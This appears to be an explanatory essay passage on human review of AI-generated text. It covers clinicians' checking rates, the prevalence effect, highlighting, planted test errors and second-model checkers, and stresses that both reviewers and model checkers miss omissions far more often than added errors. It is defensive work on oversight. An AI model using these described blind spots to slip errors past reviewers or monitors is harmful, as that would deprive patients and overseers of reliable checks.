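Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health workers at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of these, 56 used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT, at least weekly for clinical documents, mainly referral letters and discharge letters or summaries. They reported checking an average of 70 percent of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64 percent had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

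Users who trusted the tools more checked less. Those who had come across a serious error reported checking 74 percent of outputs, compared with 64 percent among those who had not. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors, and a survey cannot separate these effects. The figures are the users' own estimates, and people probably overstate how much they check. Some may also have reasonably focused their checking on riskier documents.

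### Why people miss rare errors more often

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, much as airport staff look for a knife in a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. After many images without a target, they decide more quickly that the next one has no target either.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data. As targets became rarer, the labellers missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one part of the research, when 10 percent of items were targets, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets.

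Combining several people's judgments did not fix this. If each of three people independently catches 40 percent of errors, a majority vote catches only about 35 percent. Acting whenever any one of them objects would catch about 78 percent but also produce more false alarms. An organisation that adds a second reviewer therefore has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

Because of the prevalence effect, a better model may lower its reviewers' detection rate. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 replies, a 4 percent error rate and a 70 percent detection rate left 120 errors uncaught. If a new model halves the error rate and reviewers stay as alert, they will miss 60. If their detection rate drops below 40 percent, they will miss more errors than before. But if the new model gets only 1 percent of replies wrong, at most 100 errors can get through, even if reviewers catch none. Reviewers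 would also spoil fewer good replies if they raised fewer false alarms.

The prevalence effect may differ in size when reviewers compare text with a source, because that is a different task from visual search. In the experiments on radiologists, diagnoses and patient messages, between a fifth and a half of the suggestions were wrong. If the effect applies to text, reviewers of a model that makes fewer errors would catch a smaller share of them than those participants did.

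### Highlighting doubtful passages

Pointing reviewers to the places most likely to be wrong is one possible remedy. MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested it on Accenture's business researchers, who had 70 hours to write two company profiles and could use text from ChatGPT as they liked. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes three versions of the text. The first had no highlighting. The second highlighted possible errors in orange and listed below the text, in blue, information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The third also highlighted in purple the passages that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

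| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and confirmed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time compared with no highlighting | | No significant difference | 43% on the first profile, 61% on the second |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than the other two groups, 31 percent more on the first profile and 10 percent more on the second. The version with two colours was the best choice. Marking the confirmed passages slowed readers considerably and brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because they stopped to look at text that needed no attention.

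Participants missed about half of the omissions, even with a list of them below the text. The highlighting was better than most offices could expect, because people had helped produce it. Software alone would leave more errors unmarked, and readers might take unmarked text to be safe. The researchers planted some unmarked errors to study how readers dealt with them, but the article does not report those results separately.

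Participants were free to write their own text, but their finished profiles were 60 to 80 percent identical to ChatGPT's. The groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, who led the research at MIT, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. An organisation that asked its staff whether highlighting helped might therefore conclude that it had no effect.

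### Source links, explanations and compulsory edits

A source link should help by making each check quicker. In Lijo's model, reviewers choose how long to look. If they take an average of five minutes to find an error, the model predicts that about 0.85 percent of outputs go out with one. If links to the exact paragraph cut this time to one minute, the threshold below which checking is not worthwhile falls to 1/(600 − 10), or about 0.17 percent, and so does the share of outputs that go out with an error.

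The links would also save reviewers time. In the model, the best checking time is the average time to find an error multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. For a language model with a 4 percent error rate, that is about 7.8 minutes per output without the links and 3.2 minutes with them. Since a more accurate language model would mostly save time, an organisation with limited money might do better to improve its links than to buy a slightly better language model. This prediction assumes ideal reviewers who open the links, which users of web search rarely do.

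Explanations can help or mislead, depending on their form. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A chain of steps may give the reader several places to notice a mistake. However, Sánchez warns that explanations software produces after answering may not reflect how it reached its answer. A persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

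Some organisations might require reviewers to change something in every draft, but a reviewer could comply by changing the greeting. Such a rule would affect the 15 percent of AI-written notes that physicians at UC Davis left unedited in the pilot described by Taylor and colleagues, yet the log of edits could look better without anyone having opened the source. A stricter rule would require reviewers to write down their own conclusion before seeing the model's. Sánchez recommends something similar for diagnosis, as an untested proposal, with clinicians forming their own hypotheses first and then investigating any disagreement. This would protect against copying the model's view of a case, but it would take up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

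### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

An organisation can also slip known errors into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This makes errors less rare, which should counteract the prevalence effect. It would also let reviewers experience the model's mistakes, and the Romanian users who had experienced mistakes reported checking more.

Suppose a service has 10,000 replies, of which 1 percent are wrong. Adding 300 faulty drafts would raise the error rate reviewers see to about 4 percent and, at three minutes each, take 15 hours of extra checking. If reviewers then caught 70 percent of the 100 real errors instead of 50 percent, they would stop 20 more, which works out to 45 minutes of extra checking for each. That would be well worth the time if the errors were serious, but the increase from 50 to 70 percent is an assumption.

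Planted errors are also one of the few practical ways to measure the detection rate in live work. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 83 percent. If they catch 140 of 200, it narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. The estimate applies only to errors like those planted, so you would learn little from planting wrong phone numbers about how often reviewers notice missing symptoms.

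The software also has to stop any planted error that a reviewer misses, or a false diagnosis could enter a patient's record. Testing reviewers on closed cases avoids this danger, but reviewers who recognise that a case is closed may check it more carefully than usual.

### A second model as checker

Software can also check every output without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the accuracy of each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence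 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it lowered them by a similar amount here, the extra information recovered about half of the loss. The physicians received the test result and the traffic light together, so this trial cannot show how much each contributed. The traffic light probably helped more, because a general accuracy figure cannot show which of the six recommendations to doubt.

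Using several checkers helps because they miss different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when systems are combined.

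Fox and colleagues, whose company sells tools for evaluating AI, studied this weakness. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error, and asked a model to score each note against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of asking, the model gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. Rewording the question or taking several votes made little difference.

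The researchers got better results when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note. A version that did this in a single step flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete notes. A longer procedure flagged only 24.6 percent and 2.7 percent, respectively, but also identified the missing fact and its seriousness. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 notes, 200 of them with an omission, the single-step version would flag about 74 of the 200, along with 50 complete notes. About 60 percent of its warnings would be correct, but 126 notes with an omission would carry no warning.

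Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, a diagnosis might cite a finding that had been removed from the examination section. The tests of the eight basic methods used a model with extended reasoning switched off to keep costs down. A newer model from another developer did somewhat better on omissions but showed the same gap.

Models can check people's work too. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) ran 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines through two models. The first listed suspected errors, the second filtered the list, and the researchers checked what was left. They confirmed a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline. Most were matters such as spelling and consistency, but they also included an invalid scoring formula and wrong definitions of cancer stages. Specialists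 had published these guidelines, so the models found errors that human reviewers had missed.

### When the model is more accurate than its reviewer

Better tools for reviewers may not be enough if the model is more accurate than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, but the physicians with access to it often did not use its better answers.

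Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate to begin with, but adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, fared better.

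A more recent review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics. The magazine attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to distrust and override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Reviewers can therefore reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones.

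A hypothetical case shows how hard it is to review a system that is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 hard cases correctly, a physician working alone diagnoses 40 correctly, and the physician is equally likely to be right whether or not the system is. The physician would then be right in eight of the 20 cases the system gets wrong, and wrong in 48 of the 80 it gets right. Overriding the system at every disagreement would correct eight diagnoses and introduce 48 errors. To improve on the system's accuracy, the physician would have to be more than six times as likely to override it in those eight cases as in those 48.

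The independence assumption matters because physicians who fail on the same cases as the system can correct none of its errors, while physicians who are strong exactly where it is weak could in principle correct all 20. The possibility that their strengths differ is the best argument for keeping a weaker reviewer, and the Swedish screening trial supports it, since radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the reviewer also needs a way to tell which disagreements to act on. A clear rule could help, such as asking for another test when the two disagree instead of substituting the physician's answer.

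The objection is also much weaker when reviewers compare a text with its source. A caseworker can see that a claimant never said something without being better than the model at summarising, and a paralegal can establish that a case does not exist. Such reviewers miss errors mainly when they do not check, as at the law firm whose motion cited a nonexistent case.

Reviewers may have information that the model was not given. A nurse may know that a patient cannot afford the recommended drug, and an adviser may have heard a client mention an eviction notice. The model's higher score on written test cases does not show who is right in these situations, because the test cases contain everything needed for the answer. Giving the model more of the record would reduce the reviewer's advantage but not remove it, since much of what people know about a case is not written down.

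Reviewers may lose some skill if they rely on AI for long. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without. After AI came into routine use, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of their unaided procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The study compared only the three months before and after, so a change in patients could explain part of the fall.

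Accountability is a separate reason for review. Even if the model makes fewer mistakes, a patient or claimant may need a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. This reason applies however many errors the reviewer catches, but holding reviewers accountable can be unfair when they have neither the time nor the knowledge to judge the output. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims citing AI as a possible factor.
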